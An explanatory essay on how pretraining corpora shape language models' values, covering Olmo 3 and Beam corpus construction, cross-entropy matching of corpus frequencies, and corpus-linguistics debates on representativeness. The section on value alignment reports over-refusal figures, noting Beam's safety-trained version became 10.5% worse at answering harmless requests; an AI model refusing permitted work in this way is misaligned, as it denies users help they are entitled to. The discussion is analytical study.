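# What a representative pretraining corpus would mean for value alignment

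## How a language model learns from its corpus

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by giving a huge quantity of writing to a neural network, a program with millions or billions of numbers, and adjusting those numbers until the network predicts the writing well. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude began this way. Linguists would call the writing a corpus, a collection of texts that serves as a sample of some kind of language.

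Corpus linguists have spent decades studying when a sample of text fairly represents the language as a whole. AI developers have mostly focused on which text makes the most capable model. A newer concern is how that text affects the model's conduct. A corpus contains examples of how people cheat and apologise as well as how they spell, and some of this seems to carry over into the finished assistant's behaviour. This raises a new form of the linguists' problem, which is what a corpus should be a sample of if the aim is a model that behaves well.

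### From collected text to assistant

Most developers publish too little for outsiders to trace how a corpus was made. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Only three met the criterion for disclosing the subject domains of the training text, and only two met the criterion for disclosing its languages. Two of the more open accounts are *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a much larger model from a company that lets anyone download its models.

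Both corpora start with web pages. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Reflection started with 245 billion pages, some from Common Crawl and some from outside suppliers. Both teams added academic PDFs and code.

Most of the web pages never reach the model. Ettinger and colleagues used rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, and anything a language detector did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty of the original documents.

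Much of that loss is duplication, so the figure overstates how much distinct writing disappears. Reflection's token counts separate the effect of filtering from that of removing duplicates. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads and predicts as a unit. After removing duplicates, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. Filtering rules, and then a small model that scores pages for quality, cut this to 6.7 trillion.

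Developers next decide how much of each kind of text goes into training, a step called mixing. They rarely keep the proportions they find. They upsample some text, or give it a larger share of training than it has in the source, usually by repeating it. The table compares each kind of text's share of the filtered pool with its share of training, using token counts from Reflection and from Ettinger and colleagues.

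| Model | Kind of text | Share of filtered pool | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (5.93 trillion training tokens) | Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| | Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| | Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| | Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| | Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| | Encyclopedic text | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Beam (23.8 trillion training tokens) | English web | 40.2% | 35.0% |
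| | Multilingual web | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| | Program code | 26.6% | 35.5% |
| | Science, technology and mathematics | 19.6% | 23.9% |
| | Other | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The Olmo team chose its proportions by experiment. It trained many tiny models, each on a different random mix, and measured how well each one predicted the answers to a set of benchmark questions. It then fitted a formula to the results, relating mix to performance, and searched for the mix with the best predicted score. Among the web pages, the search gave more weight to science and software. Ettinger and colleagues call the starting proportions the "natural distribution", although they are the proportions of what remains after heavy filtering.

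In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict each next token in the mix. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Building the base model took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3.

The next phase, midtraining, is in practice a shorter run on selected, more specialised text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining mix holds 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic text written by other models, mainly worked mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Reflection used 850 billion tokens to strengthen Beam's reasoning and a further 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. A tenth of the 850 billion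 came from the pretraining corpus, so that Beam would not lose what it had learned.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining mix. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because reinforcement learning gets much of its effect from the model's own attempts, and Beam made over 100 million of them.

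### What next-token prediction rewards

During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is zero for a probability of 1 and large for a probability close to 0. The average penalty over the corpus is called the cross-entropy loss, and training reduces it through a very long series of small adjustments to the network. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

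Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that open "The cashier gave her too much change, and she", and that 30% of them continue with "returned" and 70% with "kept". Treat each continuation as one token. If the model gives "returned" a probability *q* and "kept" the rest, its average loss on these sentences is

$$L(q) = -0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q)$$

If 30% of the continuations in the corpus are honest, a model that predicts 30% has an average loss of 0.361 + 0.250 = 0.611 nats. A model that predicts 10% has a loss of 0.691 + 0.074 = 0.765 nats, because it gives the honest continuations too little probability. Predicting 90% is worse still, with a loss of 1.643 nats. The slope of the loss as a function of the predicted probability *q* is −0.3/*q* + 0.7/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.3. The model therefore minimizes its loss by matching the frequency in the corpus, and the same argument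 holds for any number of continuations.

Even the best prediction has an average loss of 0.611 nats. This is the entropy of the corpus at this point, and no model can reduce it. The extra 0.154 nats for predicting 10% is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out the general result that minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising this divergence between the data and the model. The resulting probabilities are well calibrated for a real task only if the training data represent that task.

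The formula has no term for whether she ought to return the money. A model that gave honesty a probability of nine in ten would predict this corpus badly, and training would push that probability back towards three in ten.

Real networks only approximate this ideal case. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how close the approximation is in Pythia, a set of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. For a given string of tokens, Izzo counted how often each possible next token followed it in the corpus, then compared those frequencies with the model's probabilities. The measure of difference runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Most long strings occur only once in any corpus, so Izzo favoured recurring strings when choosing the test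 sample.

The match was nearly perfect for a fifth of the sample, with a distance of at most 0.0056, and agreement generally improved with model size and training. Many of the best matches were boilerplate and code with a single fixed continuation, while many of the worst were strings that occur once or twice in the corpus. For those rare strings, the models spread their probability over a range of continuations instead of reproducing the one in the corpus. The cashier example is therefore a simplification, because a model also generalises from passages that merely resemble the current one, and what it draws on changes with the surrounding context.

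Less expectedly, the 12-billion-parameter model also did poorly on strings that occur at least 10,000 times and have many different continuations. Among frequent strings, the more varied the continuations, the worse the model matched them, with a rank correlation of 0.81. It did better on longer strings. Passages about what a person does next when many options are open might well be difficult in this way, but Izzo did not look at them separately, and the hardest examples shown are mostly fragments of code and markup. Pythia is also small by current standards. A cautious reading is that pretraining brings a model's predictions closer to the frequencies in its corpus, but more so for some passages than others.

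### Value alignment, skill and fluency

As a working definition, value alignment is conduct that accords with values people would endorse. It includes honesty, avoiding harm, and accepting correction, which means letting the people responsible for a system change or stop it. The definition leaves open whose endorsement counts, which matters for the choice of corpus.

Skill is separate from alignment, and a model that writes excellent software can also write excellent malware. In post-training, Reflection trained one version of its pretrained model mainly for coding and similar tasks and another for safety, then combined what the two had learned in a single model. In the company's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Both measures matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, but hardly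 anyone would call it well aligned. Improving one can worsen the other. During reinforcement learning, the safety version became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, in relative terms.

Fluency is easy to confuse with alignment because a well-formed answer sounds sincere. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

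"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining would lead to factual errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict the corpus very poorly. It could also avoid them by matching the true distribution exactly, but that would take a prohibitive amount of data. A truthful corpus therefore does not guarantee an honest model, even when the model fits the corpus well.

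### Fidelity and curation

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, so someone has to decide what the corpus should contain, even if they do so only by taking whatever is easiest to collect. Two pressures influence that decision.

One aim in building a corpus is fidelity, the degree to which its proportions match real language use. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) give the linguists' case for it in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*. They argue that a language model always models some variety of language, a kind of language defined by who produces it, in what situation and when, even if the model's makers never asked which variety they had sampled. They attribute many faults of language models to a mismatch between the variety the makers had in mind and the one their corpus represents. For instance, if a corpus contains little writing from some social group,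 the model will tend to predict that group's language less accurately and serve its members worse.

On this view the Olmo 3 and Beam mixes are odd, because no community produces language that is 35% program code. But a call for more representative data leaves open a question that Trott asks in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*: "But 'representative' of what?" A corpus of encyclopedia articles, news and social media posts and a corpus of late-night phone conversations could each be a fair sample of some kind of language use.

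Developers are also drawn to curation, which means choosing what a corpus holds by removing, relabelling, adding or reweighting text. They already curate to make models more capable, and by their own measures it works. Ettinger and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on web text in its natural proportions and in proportions they had optimised. The models trained on the optimised mix predicted benchmark answers better on average, and did worse on only 13 of 54 tasks. Developers also curate for safety, as when Reflection filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of Beam's corpus. Choosing text for the conduct it depicts would be a small extension of this practice.

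A curator who dislikes that people keep the money in 70% of the cashier sentences could delete some of those sentences, label them as wrongdoing, commission new stories in which people hand the money back, or repeat the "returned" sentences. Including every "returned" sentence three times raises its share from 30% to 56%, and 56% becomes the prediction with the lowest loss. The new corpus looks like a better guide to what one should do with the money, but it overstates how often people in the original sentences returned it by 26 percentage points. A model that has to recognise dishonesty in others may need the original record.

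## How corpus linguists make a sample represent a language

Repeating the honest cashier sentences distorts the record only if the original sentences fairly represented a population, the corpus linguists' term for all the texts, or all the people, that a corpus stands for. Biber complained in *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993) that compilers often collect texts without defining a population. They think first about size, meaning how many texts to include and how many words to take from each. Without a defined population, nobody can assess whether the corpus is representative, and making it bigger does not help.

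A definition of the population has to say which texts fall inside it and what categories of text it contains. Two early corpora have unusually good definitions. Francis and Kucera (1964), in *Manual of Information*, describe the Brown corpus as a sample of edited English prose printed in the United States in 1961. They left out verse, plays and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to Accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, describe LOB, a British counterpart for the same year. Each corpus has 500 extracts of about 2,000 words in the same 15 categories, which range from newspaper reports and government documents to science fiction and humour. A million words is very little by the standards of language models, but the definitions are clear enough to tell whether almost any text belongs to the population.

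### Three ways to define a population

A whole language is much harder to delimit than a year of printed prose. Biber distinguished three approaches, which Váradi summarises as part of a critique in *Corpus Linguistics*. To represent production, a compiler samples people and collects what they say and write. To represent reception, the compiler collects what they hear and read instead. The third approach is to treat texts as products and sample the texts themselves, category by category. Brown and LOB are corpora of this third kind.

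Sampling the language people produce gives a very different corpus from sampling the language they receive. Suppose one person writes a 500-word letter to a friend, and another writes a 500-word newspaper article that two million people read. The two have equal weight when measured by production, but the article has two million times the letter's weight when measured by reception. A corpus of printed texts might include the article but could never include the letter.

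Atkins, Clear and Ostler held in *Corpus Design Criteria* (1992) that, strictly speaking, only production, the language people speak and write, defines a variety of language. A corpus based on reception, the language people hear and read, gives tremendous weight to very few writers and broadcasters, and most linguists would deny that a tabloid newspaper represents how any particular person talks or writes. But compilers cannot feasibly collect a representative sample of everything people produce, so in practice they have to consider both. Private conversation belongs in a general corpus on either measure. Personal and business letters have a good claim to inclusion as production, even though each has few readers. Much of the population rarely does any extended writing.

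Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, gives the example of *The Sun*, a British tabloid that was reputedly the document an ordinary English citizen was most likely to look at. This raises the question of whether a corpus of British English should contain more of *The Sun* than of anything else. A compiler who says no because the tabloid's style is a poor model for writing has started to prescribe how people should write, and the corpus will come to reflect the compiler's taste.

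### Finding something to sample from

Compilers need a sampling frame, an actual list or source of texts that stands in for the population, because they cannot draw texts at random from a definition. Brown and LOB have nearly identical designs but quite different frames.

| Kind of text | Brown (United States) | LOB (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Holdings of the Brown University Library and the Providence Athenaeum, another library in the same city | Subject index of the British National Bibliography, 1960–64 |
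| Daily newspapers | Newspapers that the New York Public Library kept on microfilm, plus the *Providence Journal* | *Willing's Press Guide*, 1961 |
| Magazines and journals | The two Providence libraries and, for some popular and hobby titles, a large second-hand magazine shop in New York | *Willing's Press Guide*, 1961 |

Biber judged Brown's frame the less representative of the two, though it provided clear boundaries and an itemised list. Two libraries in one city hold what their librarians chose to acquire, and a second-hand shop holds what people bought and later got rid of. A national bibliography comes much closer to listing everything published.

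A better list can still cause problems. Johansson and colleagues had to discard about 70% of the items they drew from the bibliography because they were not published in 1961. The press guide listed some magazines under four or five subject headings and others under only one, so a simple random draw from its index would have made some titles several times more likely to be chosen than others. It also listed so many minor news-sheets that a random draw would have missed many influential periodicals. The compilers therefore sampled mostly from the guide's more general headings, which they acknowledged biased the corpus towards major titles.

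Conversations have no catalogue to sample from, and new ones happen all the time. The compilers of the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words completed in 1994, therefore sampled people. Interviewers recruited 124 people aged 15 or over from across the United Kingdom, taking account of age, sex and social group. Each recruit used a portable tape recorder for up to a week to record their own conversations, including what other people said to them. The recordings came to about four million words, or roughly 32,000 per recruit.

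Sampling people is attractive because a census records how many there are of each age and sex, whereas nobody has a comparable count of jokes or letters. Even so, the sample was not proportional to Britain's population. According to Váradi, the recruiters aimed for equal numbers of men and women, of six age groups and of four social classes, and equal groups would match the population only by chance. These categories make 48 combinations, with fewer than three adults for each.

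A week of ordinary people's talk also contains very few lectures, court hearings or broadcast interviews, because few people produce them. The compilers collected these separately, by type of event, and speech from these events makes up somewhat more than half of the corpus's ten million spoken words. The recorded conversations make up only 4% of the whole corpus. Sinclair thought most general corpora had far too little speech, and reported estimates of the ideal share ranging from 50% to 90%.

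### Why compilers sample each category separately

Once there is a frame, the simplest method is to draw texts from it at random. Rare kinds of text are then a matter of luck. Suppose that some register, meaning a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation, such as legal writing, makes up 0.1% of the population. The chance that 1,000 random texts include no example of it is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

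If a register makes up one in every 1,000 texts, more than a third of randomly drawn 1,000-text corpora would miss it completely. Drawing about 3,000 texts would reduce that risk to 5%, but a single example would not be much use. According to *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a textbook unit from Lancaster University, Biber showed that ten samples of 2,000 words are typically enough for one category. A compiler drawing at random would need 10,000 texts to expect ten from this register.

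Stratified sampling solves the problem by dividing the population into subgroups, called strata, and drawing at random within each one. Compilers who want ten texts from the rare register can then draw just ten from its stratum. The compilers of Brown and LOB stratified by their 15 categories, and used tables of random numbers to pick the titles and then the page where each extract would begin. Francis and Kucera wanted texts chosen for "their representative quality rather than for any subjectively determined excellence".

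Stratifying also makes averages more precise, because texts of different kinds usually differ more than texts of the same kind do. Take passive verbs as an example, with made-up figures. Suppose they occur on average 2 times per thousand words in conversation and 18 times in academic prose, and that individual texts in each register vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the population is 90% conversation and 10% academic prose. The variance among all texts is

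$$\sigma^2 = 2^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (18-2)^2 = 4 + 23.04 = 27.04$$

Most of this variance comes from the difference between the two registers. If the compiler fixes the sample at exactly 90% conversation, the share of academic prose no longer varies by chance, and only the variance of 4 within each register remains. A stratified sample of 100 texts then estimates the overall rate of passives as precisely as a random sample of 676.

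Adding strata can be a drawback because it increases the amount of text a corpus needs. In Sinclair's example, a corpus needs at least a million words for every combination of its criteria. If each criterion splits the texts in two, four criteria require 16 million words and five require 32 million. Váradi points out that the choice of categories also affects what the corpus contains. If all reviews share one category, a review of an early travel book gets in only by chance, but if travel books have their own category, the compilers have to keep looking until they fill it.

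Linguists generally recommend defining strata by external criteria, which are facts about a text's situation, such as who wrote it, for whom and when. Sinclair would exclude internal criteria, which concern the language itself, from corpus design because selecting texts for their language makes later findings about that language circular. For example, a compiler who picks letters because they are polite cannot then use the corpus to find out how polite letters are.

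### The dispute over shares

After dividing the population into strata, corpus builders must decide how many texts each stratum should get. For the Brown corpus, six scholars, including Francis and Kucera, met in February 1963 and drew up the categories together. Each then gave an independent opinion on how many samples every category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the answers and later changed a few of the averages. Learned and scientific writing ended up with 80 texts, press reporting with 44 and humour with 9. They based the numbers for the finer subdivisions on how much of each was published in 1961.

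Under proportional sampling, each stratum would have the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Váradi regards this as part of what "representative" means in statistics, and asks what Brown would need to qualify. Nine of Brown's 500 texts are humour, so humour would have to make up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote that year. Nobody could establish this without a representative sample of American writing, which is what the compilers were trying to build.

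Biber thought a representative corpus should cover the full range of variation in a language. He did not want each register's share of the corpus to match its share of the language, even where that was possible. In passages that Váradi quotes, Biber puts conversation at about 90% of the texts in a language. A proportional corpus of 500 texts would therefore have 450 conversations and only 50 texts from all other registers combined, and some registers would be missing. Biber thought this would be a waste, since linguists do not need a corpus to learn that conversations resemble one another, and most of the interesting variation is in the other 10%. He also argued that books, newspapers and news broadcasts have much more influence than their numbers suggest.

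Váradi replies that it is disingenuous to fault proportional sampling for ignoring importance, since it was never meant to measure that. His more serious objection is that Biber gives no way to measure importance or influence. If compilers set each category's share by importance, their value judgements determine what goes into a corpus that should be solid evidence about language use, and choosing texts at random within each category does not fix this. Váradi also objects to redefining "representative" to suit what linguists are able to build, when the word already has a settled meaning for statisticians and the public.

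The newspapers in LOB show how hard it is to measure importance, even with circulation figures. Johansson and colleagues gave national papers 60% of the news reports and editorials and regional papers 40%, partly because national papers had a larger circulation and partly because of their influence on national life, for which there was no figure. They then had to divide the national share between daily and Sunday papers. The dailies had a total circulation of about 97 million a week, nearly four times the Sundays' 26 million. On a single day, though, the dailies had only 16 million, fewer than the Sundays. The compilers settled on three to one in favour of the dailies.

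They called the result "not representative in a strict statistical sense". But they denied that a random million words would have been ideal, because it matters who reads a text as well as who prints it. In effect, they started with the texts that were produced and adjusted the sample towards what people read. Circulation was a reasonable guide to this, but counting it by the day gave the opposite answer to counting it by the week.

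A compiler who knew the true shares could satisfy both Biber and Váradi. Suppose the made-up passives corpus has 250 conversations and 250 academic texts. Its plain average would be 10 passives per thousand words, which is far too high for the language as a whole. Weighting each register by its real share corrects this:

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 18 = 3.6$$

The compiler gets the right overall figure and still has 250 academic texts to study instead of 50. A stratified sample does not need proportional shares as long as someone knows the true proportions and can weight the results by them. Nobody knows those proportions for a living language, so Váradi's objection is strongest against claims about the language as a whole. Someone who only wants to compare academic prose with conversation does not need the 0.9 and 0.1 weights.

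Sinclair went further and denied that "correct proportions" exist, because a language has no limits. Váradi disagrees, arguing that the set of possible sentences may be infinite but people say and write a finite number of them in any given period. Váradi seems to be right about any population limited to a fixed period, but the proportions would still depend on the unit being counted. A two-minute chat and a novel each count as one text, although the novel has a few hundred times as many words. Atkins and colleagues had already noted that language has no obvious unit to sample.

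### Checking and revising the corpus

Compilers rarely collect what they planned. In *The National Corpus of Contemporary Welsh*, Knight, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the planned and actual figures for a recent corpus, which they designed with the help of census data on Welsh speakers.

| Kind of language | Planned words | Planned share | Collected words | Collected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
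| Speech | 4,000,000 | 40% | 2,865,095 | 26% |
| Writing | 4,000,000 | 40% | 3,940,082 | 35% |
| Electronic (blogs, websites, emails, texts) | 2,000,000 | 20% | 4,402,003 | 39% |

The largest gaps between the plan and the finished corpus reflect how hard each kind of language was to collect. The team wanted 900,000 words of private conversation and got 245,719. It wanted 600,000 words from blogs and got over 2.3 million. Bloggers and website owners readily gave permission, but few people used the team's phone app for recording conversations. Local partners suspected that speakers of a small language were afraid of being recognised, despite repeated promises of anonymity. Knight and colleagues had deliberately raised the share of unscripted language in their plan, and private conversation was the part of it that fell furthest short.

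Biber recommended building part of a corpus, analysing it, using the results to improve the design, and then repeating the cycle. The textbook unit *Representativeness, balance and sampling* describes one check, called saturation. The compiler divides the corpus into segments of equal size and counts how many new words each segment adds. When the number levels off, more text of the same kind will not change the vocabulary much. This check works best for narrow fields such as computer manuals, and it would not reveal that a whole register is missing. Balance is the range of text categories in a corpus and their proportions. It has no comparable measure, and the same unit calls any claim of balance "largely an act of faith".

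Sometimes an imbalance only shows up when people use the corpus. Sinclair describes a corpus from around 1980 that included a lot of literary fiction because a sponsor thought users would find "good writing" reassuring. One of the main aims was to help people learn English. When the team wrote a grammar for learners, it found that the corpus had too many of the verbs novelists use to introduce speech, such as "wail", "bark" and "grin", which learners do not need very often. The team could roughly correct for the bias because it had documented what it had put in and why. Sinclair considered such documentation the most important step in the process.

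### Size and constant renewal

Sinclair's other remedy was a larger corpus. In the Brown corpus, by Sinclair's figures, 35,065 of the 69,002 different word forms occur only once, and a lexicographer needs at least 20 examples to give even an outline of how a word is used. Studying phrases takes far more text than studying single words. If two words each occur 20 times per million words, Sinclair estimated that finding 20 examples of them together would take about 20 million words, and that a phrase of three such words would take about 200 million. A large corpus also dilutes the effect of any one long or peculiar text.

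Sinclair also proposed the monitor corpus, which takes in new text continually while software records how the language changes. In the version Váradi describes, the corpus grows until it reaches a kind of saturation, after which the software keeps only new text that differs significantly from what is already there. Linguists who supported balanced corpora once debated supporters of this open-ended kind in Oxford. Sinclair was on the open-ended side and, according to oral tradition, the audience decided that his side won.

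There is a good case for renewing a corpus. The British National Corpus had no web pages because its compilers finished it in 1994, and they did not release an update of the written part until 2021. For most of that time, people were reading web pages every day. A monitor corpus, which is regularly updated, would have included them. But if it kept only what was new, it would be a poor guide to how common anything is, because most of the ordinary text would be gone.

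Compilers can also update a corpus without making it open-ended, by repeating its design with later texts. *Sampling techniques*, by the Helsinki research unit VARIENG, describes how the compilers of the Frown corpus did this for Brown with texts from the 1990s. They matched Brown's genres and chose periodicals that had been in print continuously since the 1960s. This makes the comparison between decades cleaner but excludes any magazine founded between the two sampling periods.

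Size is a weaker argument than renewal. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a sampling frame that leaves something out. In the passives example, a corpus without conversation would give an average of 18 per thousand words instead of 3.6, whether it held a hundred texts or a hundred million. *Representativeness, balance and sampling* calls it an "arguably unwarranted assumption" that a corpus balances itself once it is large enough. Sinclair did not rely on size alone either. He wanted compilers to aim for representativeness and balance, and he did not count the World Wide Web as a corpus because nobody could say what population it sampled.

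### Representative for a particular purpose

In his later work, Biber asks what a corpus is representative for, rather than just whether it is representative. In the *Introduction* to *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) define representativeness as the extent to which a corpus permits accurate and meaningful generalisations about the patterns typical of a domain of language use. In the chapter *Corpus Representativeness*, they add that designing for representativeness, or evaluating it, requires a specific research goal that names both the domain and the linguistic feature of interest. Representativeness is therefore a matter of degree, and a corpus that is fairly representative for one purpose can be useless for another.

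Egbert and colleagues separate two sets of considerations. Domain considerations are about which kinds of text belong in the corpus, so they cover the population, the frame and the strata. Distribution considerations are about how many texts the corpus needs, which depends on how much the feature varies from one text to the next. The standard formula for estimating an average to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is

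$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{e}\right)^2$$

where *s* is the standard deviation between texts. Suppose the margin is one occurrence per thousand words. A feature with a standard deviation of 1.5 needs 9 texts, and a feature with a standard deviation of 6 needs 139. So a corpus of 50 academic articles could be large enough to study the first feature and much too small for the second, even if its coverage of the domain is perfect.

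This is a problem for general-purpose corpora. The *BNC User Reference Guide* lists the uses that the British National Corpus's planners had in mind in 1991, including dictionary publishing, language teaching and artificial intelligence. There is no reason to expect one set of shares to suit all of these equally well.

Davies (2023) wrote an angry review of the book, which criticises several widely used corpora that he created. One is the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which has about a billion words. Egbert and colleagues wrote that COCA falls short of its claim to represent the whole of contemporary American English. Davies denies making this claim and says he called the corpus balanced and deliberately avoided the word "representative".

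Davies also asks how finely compilers should divide a domain. Most people read more restaurant menus and roadside billboards in a month than poems or Westerns, yet linguists accept Westerns as a category in Brown and nobody demands one for menus. The book's definition doesn't settle this in general. The research goal could decide, which works for someone studying Westerns but not for a compiler who cannot know what users will look for. Davies adds that in a corpus as large as COCA, where each genre has over 120 million words, a small category such as menus would be negligible next to the others.

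The two sides also disagree about evidence. Egbert and colleagues surveyed thirty corpora and reported that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested any of them empirically for representativeness. Davies considers this idea of testing far too narrow. He argues that a corpus has been validated if words that linguists already regard as typically Irish are more common in its Irish part, and other corpora and studies agree, whether or not the official documentation mentions it. His point is fair for the features that people have checked but weaker for others, and agreement between two corpora means little if both leave out the same kinds of text.

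Egbert and colleagues compared the academic sections of COCA and the British National Corpus, using pairs of nouns such as "bowel disease" as one sign of academic style, and concluded that the British section was the better example of academic writing. Davies disputed this. He counted about 35 of these pairs per thousand words in COCA and 24 in the British corpus, and found that some of the most frequent British pairs were medical terms from a handful of texts, which can happen when a corpus has too few texts. But a higher count does not show that COCA is more representative. Its academic section comes entirely from peer-reviewed journals, and journal articles could easily have more noun pairs than a collection that also included textbooks and lectures. Which corpus is more representative depends on whether the population is journal articles or academic English in general.

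## Whose language a corpus for alignment should represent

A linguist who studies academic English can tell from the research question which population to sample, but a developer's goal of building a well-behaved assistant doesn't determine a population. In a paper released in 2024 and published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025, Grieve and colleagues suggested sampling the language of the whole society that the model will serve. They expect that sample to reflect the society's values as well.

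### The argument from varieties of language

The argument for a representative corpus rests on two claims. The first is that every language model models some variety of language, such as a dialect, which belongs to a social group, or a register, which belongs to a situation. The second is that a society's values and expectations show in how its members use language. If both claims are true, a corpus that covers the society's dialects and registers in balance also covers its values, and a model trained on it will learn them.

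Much of the appeal of a representative corpus is that nobody has to write the values down first. Balancing dialects should keep one social group's values from being treated as everyone's, and balancing registers should help the model do what people expect in all the situations where they use it. Grieve and colleagues call a mismatch between the corpus and the intended language variety "varietal misalignment" and believe it is a major source of misalignment in language models.

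A model trained only on American English would tend to misread a British user who mentions the boot of a car or the underground, so it would serve British users worse. Grieve and colleagues extend this argument to stereotypes. They argue that models portray some groups badly partly because the corpus has plenty of what other people wrote about those groups and little of what the groups wrote about themselves. They add that repairs after pretraining can backfire, citing earlier research in which detoxified models wrote less about the groups that the toxic text had targeted.

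The vocabulary example depends only on the uncontroversial fact that words differ between dialects. The claim about values depends on much more, and Grieve and colleagues offer it as theory, without an experiment. They also concede that a model trained on a socially balanced corpus of English could still produce racist text, because some English text is racist. Such a model might distribute its stereotypes more equitably, but it would fall short of the society's moral aspirations.

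Suppose that 5% of the texts that bear on a question endorse cruelty. A model that matches the corpus perfectly will endorse cruelty in 5% of its answers, so someone who asks it 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one cruel answer. The developer could make the model always give its most probable answer, which would remove the cruelty here but also every harmless minority view. On a question where 51% of the texts endorsed cruelty, the model would then endorse it every time. Post-training can lower the model's initial 5% rate.

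Grieve and colleagues propose to solve the problem by weighting. If society has disadvantaged some group, or wants to encourage its worldview, developers can give that group's varieties a larger share of the corpus. To see how far this goes, suppose the corpus has two varieties. One makes up a quarter of it and endorses cruelty in 2% of the relevant texts, and the other makes up the rest and does so in 6%:

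$$0.25 \times 2\% + 0.75 \times 6\% = 5\%$$

Swapping the two shares lowers the rate to 3%. Dropping the crueller variety lowers it to 2%, which is still 20,000 answers in a million, and leaves the model unable to serve the people who speak that variety. No weighting of the varieties can push the rate below that of the variety with the lowest rate. To lower it further, developers have to select texts within a variety by what the texts endorse, which is ordinary curation and no longer depends on sociolinguistics.

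Weighting also removes the proposal's main attraction, because someone has to decide which worldviews to encourage. They can't base that decision on a balanced sample of the society's language, since the sample contains all of the worldviews.

### What people write and what they value

The argument's step from language use to values is doubtful. How often people write about something is a poor measure of how many approve of it. A thriller, a court judgment and a boast may all describe the same beating with different attitudes towards it. Grieve and colleagues could reply that condemnation is also a pattern of language use, and that a model can learn from the surrounding words how people regard a beating. That seems right, so a corpus full of descriptions of crimes can still teach a model what people disapprove of. But the model also has to express one of these attitudes when it answers a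 user, and a balanced corpus alone does not determine which.

Text is not a reliable record of what people do, either. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used word counts from about a trillion words of web text to show how much the frequency of events in writing differs from their frequency in life, a discrepancy they call reporting bias. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" occurs 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident figures for 2006. The last column below gives the number of mentions per crash.

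| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because people also write about crashes from other years and countries, but correcting for that would not close a gap this wide. Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the gap. People leave out what their readers already know or can infer, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests them. The bias differs between genres, so a better balance of registers would change it but not remove it.

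Reporting bias makes the cashier sentences harder to interpret, because the corpus is compatible with two explanations. The customer keeps the money in 70% of them, perhaps because returning it is so normal that people rarely write about it. Or perhaps most people do keep the money, and the 30% in which the customer returns it is inflated because good deeds are pleasant to write about.

Norms may be easier to recover from text than how often things happen. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people reveal their expectations when they mention exceptions. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. By the same reasoning, "she kept the money, and nobody seemed to mind" implies that people usually would mind. A model might therefore get a fair idea of what people expect of one another even from a corpus that badly misrepresents how they behave.

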